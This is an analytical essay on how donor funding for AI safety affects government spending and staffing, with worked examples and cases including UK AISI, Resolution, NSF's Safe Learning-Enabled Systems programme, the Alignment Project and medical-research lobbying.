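A government can approve money for AI safety quickly, but it needs people to spend it well. It needs researchers to apply for grants, experts to judge the proposals, and staff for its institutes. Donors pay to train researchers whom public bodies may later fund or hire, but they also compete for the experienced researchers whom those bodies need now.

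### How training can raise public spending

Suppose an agency has £30 million to award in grants of £500,000 each but receives only 40 proposals worth funding. It spends £20 million and returns the rest to the treasury. A donor then spends £5 million on training and small first grants, which lead to ten more good proposals. The agency now spends £25 million, so r is +1, although nobody in government has changed their mind about the field. The agency's budget covers only 60 grants, so once there are more good proposals than that, further training raises public spending only if the legislature enlarges the budget.

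The UK government says the Alignment Project supported 60 projects in its first round, so British grant programmes do not seem short of applicants. Experienced staff are harder to find. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them. Donor-funded training is therefore more likely to help public institutes fill posts than to help them spend their grant budgets.

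Donors can also pay for methods that public bodies later use. Conn and colleagues argue that philanthropy makes later federal funding less risky. A foundation pays for the first experiments and bears the loss if they fail. If they succeed, the researcher can use the results to apply for a public grant.

Research on AI control seems to have followed a similar path. Redwood Research pioneered the subject with donors' money, and UK AISI later built its own programme. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no AI developer had control measures when that programme began, so the institute's researchers had to simulate defences and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor their models for dangerous behaviour. The government might have taken up control research without Redwood, but it would have had less work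 to build on.

### Where public institutes find their staff

The training argument would be best tested by counting how many people at public institutes began their careers on donors' money. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published such a count. UK AISI's *About* page describes more than 100 technical staff from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, but gives no breakdown. Its job advertisements mention former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

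Its senior staff mostly came from companies, universities and other parts of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led a team at OpenAI. Irving and the research director Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until August 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

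A list of recent employers can leave out earlier donor-funded work. Before joining OpenAI, Leung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that relied heavily on philanthropy. In the United States, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that received funding from Open Philanthropy, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the institute that is now CAISI. These cases show that some people move from donor-funded work into government, but not how often this happens.

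Training programmes publish more about their alumni. MATS, a largely donor-funded programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed its first four cohorts for its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). Of the 72 alumni who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment or control, either for an employer or independently. But only 46 per cent replied, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to do so. The 78 per cent figure also combines public institutes with companies and nonprofits. If most graduates go to companies, donors are training staff for the AI industry, and public bodies benefit only from those who later move to them.

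### Early awards and later public grants

Foundations that support young scientists often point to the public grants their winners later receive. Most of those winners were strong candidates to begin with, so many would have received the grants anyway. Suppose 40 per cent of a foundation's winners later get a public grant, compared with 10 per cent of all rejected applicants and 32 per cent of those who only just missed the award. If narrow winners do as well as other winners, the award's effect is closer to 8 percentage points than to the 30 suggested by comparing winners with all rejected applicants.

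In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared recent PhDs whose review scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for a large Dutch grant programme. Over the next eight years, those just above it accumulated more than twice as much research funding, a difference of about €180,000. Better research did not seem to explain the gap. Part of it arose because rejected applicants were less likely to apply again.

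The Dutch programme was public, so the study does not show that a private award would have the same effect. But an early private grant could encourage a researcher to keep applying for grants, whatever reviewers think of the donor.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists who narrowly missed NIH grants with those who narrowly won them. The narrow losers were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who stayed published more influential work than the narrow winners. A donor who funded every rejected applicant would keep more people in the field, though not necessarily the ones who would have contributed most.

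Private awards can greatly improve individual researchers' chances of winning public grants without raising public spending. When an agency has more good proposals than it can fund, a researcher who wins a grant because of an earlier private award displaces another applicant. For the field, r is positive only if the displaced applicant worked outside AI safety, or if stronger applications later persuade the legislature to increase funding.

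### What higher pay does to a public budget

Training a researcher takes years, but a donor can help a nonprofit hire an experienced one within weeks. If few experienced researchers exist, some of the donated money raises salaries instead of paying for more research.

Most spending on research and development goes on salaries, and the number of scientists changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of its effectiveness may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay higher wages, so public spending displaced some of their research.

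In AI safety, donors could raise costs for governments in the same way. If pay rose by 20 per cent, a public institute that spends £10 million a year on 100 researchers at £100,000 each could employ only 83 on the same budget, and would lose about 17 per cent of its research. If it instead spent 30 per cent of its budget on computing power whose price did not change, and kept the same balance of staff and computing, it would lose about 12 per cent.

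The treasury could instead raise the institute's budget to £12 million and keep all 100 researchers. Public spending would then rise by £2 million because of the donors, which counts as crowding in, even though the institute does no more research. If the institute refuses to raise pay and leaves posts empty, its spending falls and r is negative. The same shortage of staff can therefore make r positive or negative.

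The size of the pay rise depends on how quickly new people enter the field. Suppose the number of researchers grows by ε per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay. Total salary spending is pay times the number of researchers, so it is proportional to pay to the power 1 + ε. The table shows what happens if donors increase the field's total salary spending by 44 per cent while the public institute's budget stays fixed.

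| Response of supply (ε) | Rise in pay | Rise in researchers across the field | Researchers the public institute can employ, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0% | 69 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 83 |
| 3 | About 10% | About 31% | 91 |

If supply responds at all, the field gains researchers while the public institute loses some. The last row could satisfy a donor interested only in the total, but the institute would still have a smaller team to advise ministers. Training programmes raise ε, but only after people have completed them and gained experience.

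These figures probably overstate donors' effect on pay for AI engineers in general, because AI companies also compete for them and offer shares that nonprofits cannot match. Donors may affect pay more in narrow specialties. Irving argues that safety work inside companies covers a fairly small range of strategies. If companies employ few alignment theorists, for example, one large grant could change their pay.

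Competition for computing power is less serious. AI companies buy far more of it than safety donors do, so grants are unlikely to affect its price much. UK AISI also has priority access to the British government's computing programme, which it values at more than £1.5 billion, and can test leading models before their release. This access helps it recruit people it could not attract with pay alone.

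### Resolution and UK AISI

Resolution, the alignment organisation that Irving now leads, is the clearest case of donors and a government competing for the same people. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is unconditional and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder. The two organisations went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the announcement to the week of 10 July, so the talks must have begun by about the end of May.

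Before the launch, Irving wrote that UK AISI had been his favourite job so far and that he would continue to advise it, but that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He would therefore probably have left even without the grant, and might have joined an AI company. Resolution says that joining one was a natural alternative, which its founders rejected partly because they wanted to be free to speak out if they found that alignment was very hard.

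Irving's reasons don't explain why colleagues went with him. Resolution's founding team included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI's Alignment Team, and according to the launch announcement, more of that team's researchers were joining. Others came from Timaeus, a research group that had worked with the team. The former AISI staff may have wanted to keep working with Irving, to work on a larger research programme, or to earn more.

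The table compares the salaries in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for technical staff with those in Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, an advertisement for posts in Berkeley, California. The remote salaries are for research engineers and come from Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Sterling amounts use the October exchange rate. Both organisations use the same grade numbers, but a given grade may not require the same experience at each.

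| Grade | UK AISI | Resolution, remote | Resolution, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $87,000 to $101,000 | $141,000 | $236,000 |
| 4 | $114,000 to $127,000 | $208,000 | $346,000 |
| 5 | $141,000 to $154,000 | $270,000 | $451,000 |
| 6 | $168,000 to $181,000 | $402,000 | $670,000 |
| 7 | $195,000 | $738,000 | $930,000 |

UK AISI's highest salary is lower than Resolution's lowest in Berkeley, even after adding the institute's generous pension contribution, which brings the top package to about $224,000. Berkeley is expensive, and Resolution considers remote engineers only in exceptional cases, so the difference in living standards is smaller than the pay gap in the table. The British government has already stretched its own rules to pay this much. Nearly half of the institute's top salary is a special allowance for technical staff, added to an ordinary civil service salary.

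Donors have encouraged higher pay. Coefficient says it often asks its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for talent. Resolution describes its own pay as well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. Resolution and Coefficient's grantees compete for staff mainly with AI companies, but their offers also compete with those of public institutes that recruit the same people.

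The three people Resolution named are a small loss from UK AISI's technical staff of more than 100. The loss to alignment research was larger, because they and the unnamed colleagues who followed came from one team, which had also run the Alignment Project. The institute has not closed that line of work. In October 2026, its *Current openings* still listed an Alignment group, which was looking for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. The institute was also inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors.

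None of this appears in r, since there is no sign that ministers reduced UK AISI's funding because Resolution existed. But the government's money buys less if the people it wants have left, or if it has to pay more to replace them.

They can still do some of their government work from outside. Resolution plans to publish its research openly by default, after checking whether anyone could misuse it, so UK AISI can use the results. The institute might have had less access to their work if they had moved to an AI company. But Irving also describes tasks that he could do only because he worked in government. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Officials can still ask an outside adviser for help, but someone who works alongside them is more likely to hear about a decision in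 time to influence it.

### Other departures from public institutes

Berger told Smith that the US and UK institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". Recent events support this. Berger also suggested that regulators could later hire the experts donors support now.

UK AISI has changed director twice in a short period. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott. Beaumont then returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The institute also appointed Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up her full-time roles because of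 personal circumstances and become the institute's vice-chair. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page also lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director.

CAISI has had similar trouble. Chris Fall, appointed director in April 2026, resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, who leads the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI, became acting director.

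The announcements do not link these leadership changes to AI safety donors, and several of the people stayed in government or kept a connection to it. Public institutes would evidently have staffing problems even without competition from philanthropy. But competition matters more to an employer that already struggles to fill posts, and CAISI has very little money to compete with. If CAISI paid everyone Resolution's lowest Berkeley salary, its $10 million would cover 42 people and leave nothing for computing power or offices. Resolution plans to have more than 60 staff within six months, according to a job listing on the Opportunities Board.

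### When new researchers replace those who leave

Whether donors help public bodies overall depends partly on how soon the people they train become useful. Suppose donor-funded organisations hire ten experienced researchers away from public institutes this year, and donors pay to train 30 new people every year. One trainee in ten joins a public institute, three years after training. If the institutes cannot replace the staff they lost, they remain below their original strength until year 7 and don't make up the lost work until year 12. If they can replace five of the ten immediately, they exceed their original strength in year 5 and make up the lost work by year 8.

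The example uses invented numbers and treats a trainee with three years' experience as equal to the researcher who left, but learning to run a research team usually takes longer. It counts only trainees who join public institutes, though public bodies also benefit from trainees elsewhere who produce methods or apply for grants.

The delay is a problem for donors who expect rapid progress in AI. Coefficient says that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years. If so, trainees who reach public institutes in the 2030s may come too late to make up for experienced staff who leave in 2026. A donor who expects slower progress has more reason to accept a temporary loss of staff.

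Hiring can also reduce the supply of future researchers. Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and reduce opportunities for newcomers. Irving recommends UK AISI to people early in their careers partly because its research leaders will mentor them. When such leaders move to an organisation that does not take beginners, the field can lose a place to train as well as a public adviser. Resolution hopes to limit the damage by working with organisations that focus on training, and a small part of its grant is intended to be passed on to others.

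People who leave government for nonprofits can still help public bodies by training researchers. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* features a former senior adviser to UK AISI who now runs research programmes and mentors researchers at Constellation, a nonprofit. If some of those researchers later join a public body, that would partly offset the loss of the adviser.

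Donors could also reduce the conflict by changing where their grantees recruit. Coefficient's Project Tailwind looks for people to found new AI safety organisations, and Coefficient thinks many suitable founders currently work at leading AI companies. Hiring them brings people into independent research without taking them from government. Donors could also pay for staff to work in public institutes on secondment, as they already do with some policy fellowships in government offices. UK AISI accepts secondments, so it could gain staff this way without matching Resolution's salaries, if officials were willing to accept people paid by a private donor.

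## Programmes that donors and governments pay for together

Donors can pay for part of a government's work by funding researchers seconded to it, and they can also share the cost of a whole grant programme. Sharing the cost can protect public spending if each side pays only on condition that the other does. If the donor's gift is unconditional, it stays in the field when officials cut their own budget, so the cut does limited damage. If the donor would withdraw too, the programme loses two pounds for every pound that officials save.

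We can compare the two using the earlier worked example, in which a government with a budget of 100 puts a weight of 0.25 on AI safety and spends 20 on it when donors give nothing. Suppose donors now offer up to 20, on different terms.

| Donors' offer | Public spending | Donors' money | Total for the field | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 | n/a |
| 20, unconditionally | 4 | 20 | 24 | −0.8 |
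| A pound for each public pound, up to 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 20, but only if the government spends at least 25 | 25 | 20 | 45 | +0.25 |

Under the pound-for-pound offer, the government chooses G to maximise ln(100 − G) + 0.25 ln(2G). It has a reason to spend more, because each public pound brings in a second one, but also a reason to spend less, because the field is better funded. With logarithms these two effects cancel out, so the government still spends 20. In the last row, the government would rather spend 25 and receive the gift than spend 20 without it. Donors could set the minimum as high as about 38 before the government would prefer to refuse.

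These results depend on officials believing that the donor would withhold the money, and a donor who cares about AI safety may find that hard to do. If the government spent 4 and the donor withheld its 20, the field would have 4 instead of 24. Officials who expect the donor to pay regardless will treat the offer as unconditional.

### Matches, pooled funds and top-ups

In a true match, one funder pays only if another does, and would otherwise have spent the money on something else. In a pooled fund, several funders contribute to one pot and a single organisation awards the grants, but the funders don't have to make their contributions conditional on each other's. A top-up is a gift to a programme after officials have set its public budget, so it makes the programme larger but cannot have attracted that public money.

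A match is illusory if the government would have spent the matching money on the same work anyway. Suppose a ministry sets aside £10 million for alignment grants and offers to match donations pound for pound, and donors give £4 million. If the ministry adds £4 million and returns the other £6 million to the treasury, the donors have attracted £4 million of public money and r is +1. If it spends the full £10 million on alignment regardless, r is zero. The ministry's announcement could be identical in both cases, so donors should ask what happens to unclaimed matching money.

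Donors can make illusory offers too. A foundation might promise $5 million to a joint programme when it would otherwise have given the same universities $5 million directly. Officials who know this have little reason to add public money in return. (Matches between private donors can mislead in the same way.)

Many cases fall somewhere between true and illusory. If the government pays m dollars for each donated dollar, and would have spent a fraction c of that money on the field anyway, then

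r = m × (1 − c)

A three-to-one match with c = 0.5 gives an r of +1.5. Funders announce m, but nobody observes c.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for research on how to make machine-learning systems safe, including in cars, hospitals and finance. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million for each project. It named Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures as NSF's partners.

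Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. If this was all the donors gave, the federal government planned to contribute $15 million, or three dollars for each donated dollar. NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, so at least $5.9 million of that was federal even if NSF spent the entire gift in that round. NSF described the whole $10.9 million as its own investment, but counting it all as federal spending would wrongly include part of the gift in the government spending it attracted.

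The agency also funded a second round. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists two three-year awards from the programme, both starting in October 2024.

It is hard to tell whether NSF or Open Philanthropy acted first. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post, NSF announced the call after a year of negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's support was "essential to creating this opportunity". The quoted phrase thanks a donor, so it is weak evidence about what NSF would have done alone.

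The wording of the call suggests that both sides influenced its scope. It refers to the partners' "joint goals", and its list of dangers includes systems that competently pursue objectives nobody intended, a central worry of AI safety donors. NSF also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of models. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would make systems safer only by improving ordinary measures such as accuracy. The LessWrong post describes the second exclusion as ruling out research that would greatly advance AI capabilities, but one commenter was not sure the wording went that far.

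NSF ran the expert review and made the awards, and donors had no vote on which proposals won. Donors could watch the process, read anonymized reviews, and see grantees' reports, but their employees could not take part in any proposal.

If the donors gave $5 million and NSF spent $15 million, the donors' effect on government spending depends on what NSF would have spent on the same research without them.

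| NSF spending without the donors | r |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +3 |
| $7.5 million | +1.5 |
| $15 million | 0 |
| $20 million | −1 |

The grantees' backgrounds are a reason to doubt the first row. Most of them came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly) and the study of computer-controlled physical systems, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). NSF already had a grant programme for that last field, so some of these researchers could probably have won federal money for related work. The new call may still have changed what they worked on, because NSF rejected without review any proposal that lacked a safety plan.

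There is no sign that Congress gave NSF extra money because of the partnership, so the federal share probably came from money that would otherwise have gone to other computing research. If so, r could be well above zero for AI safety but zero for science as a whole.

NSF later archived the programme and does not appear to have issued a third call. The case for continuing, made at the Pennsylvania workshop, had been that safety is a good use of public research funds because companies give it a lower priority, since it is hard to make money from.

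Federal money for related research followed. In June 2026, NSF and the defence research agency DARPA announced AI Forge, a programme of university-led research on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attacks, in collaboration with CAISI. But DARPA (2026) traces AI Forge to the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, and the research agenda draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from defence and intelligence agencies. NSF's announcement mentions neither the earlier programme nor any philanthropic donor. The $5 million gift may have helped prepare some future applicants, but the government's interest in national security explains AI Forge better.

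### The Alignment Project

The British programme had many more partners. UK AISI opened the Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025, with more than £15 million available (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, 2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called this a meaningful addition to the field's funding. In February 2026, new backers added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

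| Type of backer | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research institutes | UK AISI, UKRI, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Philanthropies and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |
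| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million. UK AISI does not say how much each of the others gave, or how much of the total is public money. The project also offers researchers computing credits and investment from private funders, and it is unclear how much of this the £27 million includes. Coefficient, the field's largest donor, is not on the list.

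More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought grants. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects, in fields from mathematics to economics, with an average award of about £450,000. At that average, the initial £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the February money for another 27. The later backers therefore seem to have enlarged the programme, but these figures do not show whether those backers attracted any public money.

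OpenAI and Microsoft clearly contributed after the British government did. Their contributions look like top-ups to a pooled fund, and neither UK AISI nor the UK government announced any public money in return. For OpenAI's £5.6 million, r is therefore probably close to zero so far.

The order in which backers joined at the launch is harder to work out, because UK AISI announced the public and private ones together. It may have used donors' pledges to persuade UKRI and ARIA to join, or the reverse. If donors' pledges led the two agencies to move money into alignment from other research, r was positive for AI safety. But UK AISI could just as easily have persuaded the agencies without those pledges.

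In either case, donors cannot have raised the institute's overall budget for the launch, because the Spending Review had set it the month before. They could only have changed how the institute spent it. Sharing the cost of grants might have encouraged managers to spend more on outside research, since each pound would go to a larger and more visible programme. Or it might have let them spend less on it and keep the rest for testing.

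In February 2026, UK AISI promised to open a second round of the programme that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI gave no reason for the change. Staff departures are the simpler explanation, though managers may instead have thought that donors had made another round less urgent. Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the project had by then left for Resolution, with funding from Coefficient. If their departure caused the delay, a donor disrupted a joint programme by hiring the people who ran it, and officials had not changed their minds about its value. The October Budget then gave the institute another £120 million, so the missing round does not mean that government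 support for UK AISI was falling.

### When governments offer the match

The terms of the partnership in both AI safety programmes are mostly private. Under a more explicit arrangement in Texas, the state adds public money to private gifts for eight public universities. Researchers at Southern Methodist University compared these universities with others outside the scheme and found that participation was associated with a 37.2 per cent rise in private gifts, or about $6.7 million more a year, according to Inside Higher Ed. Denisa Gándara, one of the researchers, suggested that a match attracts donors because their money goes further and they see that the state values the research.

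The 37.2 per cent increase is an effect of public money on private giving, whereas r measures the effect in the other direction. Some of the increase may have come from donors who brought forward gifts they already planned, or who gave to a participating university instead of another one. Those gifts would still help the eight universities, but the figure would then overstate the benefit to research as a whole.

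Matching also makes state spending depend on gifts, but it produces a positive r only while matching money remains to be claimed, and only if the state would not otherwise have given the universities the same money. If a legislature takes the cost of the match out of the universities' ordinary funding, a gift that triggers the match moves state money from one budget line to another without increasing the total.

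The government uses England's Charity Research Support Fund to help universities with the indirect costs of research that charities pay for. Charities usually cover direct costs, such as researchers' salaries and materials, but not a share of buildings and administration. The government sets a total for the year and divides it broadly in proportion to the research income that each university wins from charities through open competition.

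To an individual university, this looks much like a match. Suppose the fund is worth £20 million and charities give universities £100 million in total, so that each charity pound brings 20 pence. A university with £10 million of charity income receives £2 million. If it wins another £1 million from a charity, its share of the fund rises by about £180,000. Because the fund stays at £20 million, the other universities together lose the same amount. For research as a whole, r is zero until ministers enlarge the fund.

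Charities can argue for a larger public contribution because, unless public money also increases, every increase in their own giving leaves universities with more unfunded costs. In the example, if charities raised their total to £125 million, the public contribution would fall from 20 pence to 16 pence per pound. A gift that covers only part of a project's cost can therefore put pressure on the public budget, but officials can decline to spend more, as California did when the Allen Telescope Array needed money to keep running.

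Neither model would transfer easily to AI safety. Much of the philanthropic money goes to independent organisations, which could not draw on a fund for university overheads. Donors already outspend governments, so a state offer to match their gifts would subsidise the side with more money. An offer by donors to match new public money would be better targeted, provided officials believed the donors would otherwise withhold their money.

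### Steering public priorities

Lemos and Charles, in *Patriotic Philanthropy*, object that gifts to government let wealthy people direct public policy without persuading voters. Their main example is Baltimore, where in 2016 the billionaires John and Laura Arnold gave $360,000 for a plane that filmed the city for up to ten hours a day so that police could trace people's movements. A contract paid from taxes would have needed approval from a five-member city board. The gift let police avoid that step, and the public learned of the programme only when Bloomberg exposed it.

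Lemos and Charles argue that a targeted gift gives donors more control than lobbying does, because donors can make the money conditional on the policy they want. Officials find such offers hard to refuse because they would otherwise have to borrow, charge fees or raise taxes.

This objection is strongest when r is high, because donors who count a high r as success cannot also deny influencing public priorities. If r really was +3 for the NSF programme, $5 million of private money redirected $15 million of federal research spending, and Congress never voted on the change.

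NSF's rules address part of the objection. The agency published the terms, opened the competition to universities across the country, and kept donors out of the decisions on awards, none of which happened in Baltimore. The projects it chose also suggest that donors did not get everything they wanted. Most of the first 11 concerned topics such as robots, vehicles, power systems and machine learning for control, though Harvard's, on keeping tools like ChatGPT within their intended behaviour, was closer to the donors' usual interests. But the partners had agreed the subject before the rules on awards came into force, so any donor who helped choose it had already influenced where the money would go.

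UK AISI also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies pay into its grant fund, the Alignment Project. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund and equals roughly 8 per cent of the institute's regular annual budget. That is probably too little to make the institute depend on the company, but it could make an unfavourable test result more awkward to publish. Roles also overlap because the field is small. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, received a grant. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which reduces the risk of favouritism. Publishing each backer's share and any conditions attached to it would help outsiders judge the companies' influence.

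### What happens when a partner leaves

Joint funding can also leave a government less able to act alone. Lemos and Charles warn that private money can make a government appear to do more, by paying for things it can't afford, while its own capacity stays weak. A ministry that relied on donors for its alignment grants would discover this weakness when the donors left.

Conditions discourage each side from cutting first, since it would lose the other's money, but they make a sudden end more likely in one respect, because once one side leaves, the other is free to follow. In the worked example, a government that spent 25 to secure a gift of 20 would go back to spending 20 if the donor withdrew. The field would then lose 25, made up of the gift of 20 and 5 in government money.

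Neither case in AI safety ended that abruptly for the researchers involved. NSF's grants last up to three or four years, so the October 2024 projects have money until September 2027 whether or not the programme returns. Those grants did not protect people who had planned to apply for the next round. The 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out in the Alignment Project's first round may have spent months preparing for a second one.

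Purely public programmes also end early, and a fund with several backers can be more stable because it may survive the loss of one. Partners can reduce the remaining risk by committing money for several rounds at the start and agreeing a notice period. A donor could also promise to reduce its share gradually while the government's share rises. Officials would then have to decide before the donor left whether they were willing to pay for the programme alone.

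## Donor-funded advocacy and the political reaction to it

Donors who want governments to spend more on AI safety can also pay people to lobby for it. The gift in the formula for r is then the cost of the campaign, so r can be much larger than in a joint research programme. If a foundation spends $1 million on advocacy and Congress gives CAISI $10 million that it would otherwise have refused, r is +10. A campaign can also provoke opponents into cutting a budget they would otherwise have left alone, which makes r negative.

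The best evidence on whether such campaigns work comes from American medical research, where patient groups have lobbied Congress for decades.

### Lobbying for research on rare diseases

Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, tracked NIH funding for 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. They took data on lobbying spending from organisations' disclosures to the Senate. To be included, a group had to have spent at least $10,000 on lobbying in some six-month period and declared an interest in research on at least one of the diseases. About 50 groups qualified, from the American Cancer Society to the International Rett Syndrome Association.

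Lobbying seems to have worked through Congress, which often urges the NIH to support research on a particular disease in the reports that accompany appropriations bills. Hegde and Sampat call this a soft earmark, because it encourages the agency to act without setting aside money. They compared each disease with itself in other years and adjusted for deaths, scientific publications and earlier NIH grants. In one version of the analysis, doubling the lobbying for a disease was associated with roughly 30 per cent more soft earmarks the following year.

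The NIH awards some grants to researchers who propose their own ideas and others through calls for proposals on subjects it chooses. In an appendix, Hegde and Sampat report that the NIH awarded significantly more money through these calls a year after soft earmarks. The estimate for researchers' own proposals was also positive, but much smaller and not statistically significant. Once they accounted for earmarks, they detected no separate link between lobbying and grants.

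Less than a third of NIH grants come from calls for research on specific subjects, which limits what lobbyists can achieve. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, lobbying and earmarks changed which diseases received between 3 and 15 per cent of the agency's new spending on rare diseases.

Even the lower figure may include some money that scientific progress would have attracted anyway. For example, scientists reported the genetic cause of Rett syndrome in 1999, and annual publications on the disease rose from about 50 to 122 in 2001. Such a discovery gives a patient group more reason to lobby and the NIH more reason to fund research. Adjusting for publications only partly corrects for this, because officials can hear about a promising result before the papers appear.

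Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying was more likely to be associated with changes in funding when a disease offered better scientific opportunities. They see this as a point in lobbying's favour, because patient groups may have been giving Congress useful information. They concluded that lobbying influences federal research funding but does not necessarily distort it.

### Who pays for a successful campaign

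A more critical 2012 study by the sociologist Rachel Best covered 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. It combined data on federal research spending with nonprofits' tax records, testimony to Congress and death rates. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more than those with weaker ones, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*.

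Much of this seems to have come at the expense of other diseases. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) reports that NIH funding shifted away from diseases whose supporters could not afford to lobby. Cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia were among those that lost the most. The NIH's total budget was growing quickly at the time, so a disease could lose part of its share and still receive more money each year. The value of r was positive for a single disease but could have been close to zero for medical research as a whole, although neither study tested whether the combined lobbying helped the NIH's total budget grow.

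Best also found that campaigns changed how Congress judged the whole budget. After AIDS activists won large increases, advocates for other diseases complained that their diseases received fewer research dollars per death. Policymakers then pressed the NIH to match spending more closely to death rates, although its officials preferred scientific criteria. Lung and liver cancer still gained far less than would be expected from their death rates, which Best attributes to stigma. Patients with pancreatic cancer often die too soon to campaign.

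People who are sick have a personal reason to lobby for research on their disease. Hardly anyone has a similar reason to lobby for AI safety, because the people whom a future accident might harm do not know who they are. Donors can fairly argue that this advocacy would not exist without their money, but for the same reason critics can easily call it artificial.

### Fellowships, think tanks and public campaigns

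Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extreme risks from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their spending created a supply of people who went on to work in think tanks, the federal government, universities and AI companies.

Policy fellowships are the most direct route for donors to influence government spending. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in a senator's office might explain what CAISI does or help draft a request for its budget. But the fellow works for the senator, who may have taken her on because he already cared about AI. A fair test of fellows' influence would compare offices that received one with similar offices that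 applied without getting one. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

Some advocates now try to reach the public directly. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public".

ControlAI mainly campaigns for governments to restrict the development of dangerous AI, and such campaigns affect research budgets only indirectly. New rules might raise spending by requiring a public body that can test models. But companies that would gladly accept more public research, which demands much less of them, may fight the rules. Legislators who side with these companies may then distrust every request from the same donors.

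### Requests for NIST and CAISI

The closest match between a request and a budget came in fiscal 2024. Two Democratic and two Republican senators asked for $10 million to establish the US AI Safety Institute, in a letter published by Senator Young's office (2024). They expected NIST to spend it on staff, testing and joint research. The institute received that amount that year. The letter does not mention an outside campaign, and the senators may have made the request without one.

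In April 2024, over 80 organisations urged Congress to meet NIST's request for $48 million for its AI work. The signatories listed by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped lead the effort, include the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which have received grants from Open Philanthropy, but also Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Retail Federation. Nine months later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was still asking for the money in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), and the institute's own allocation stayed at $10 million.

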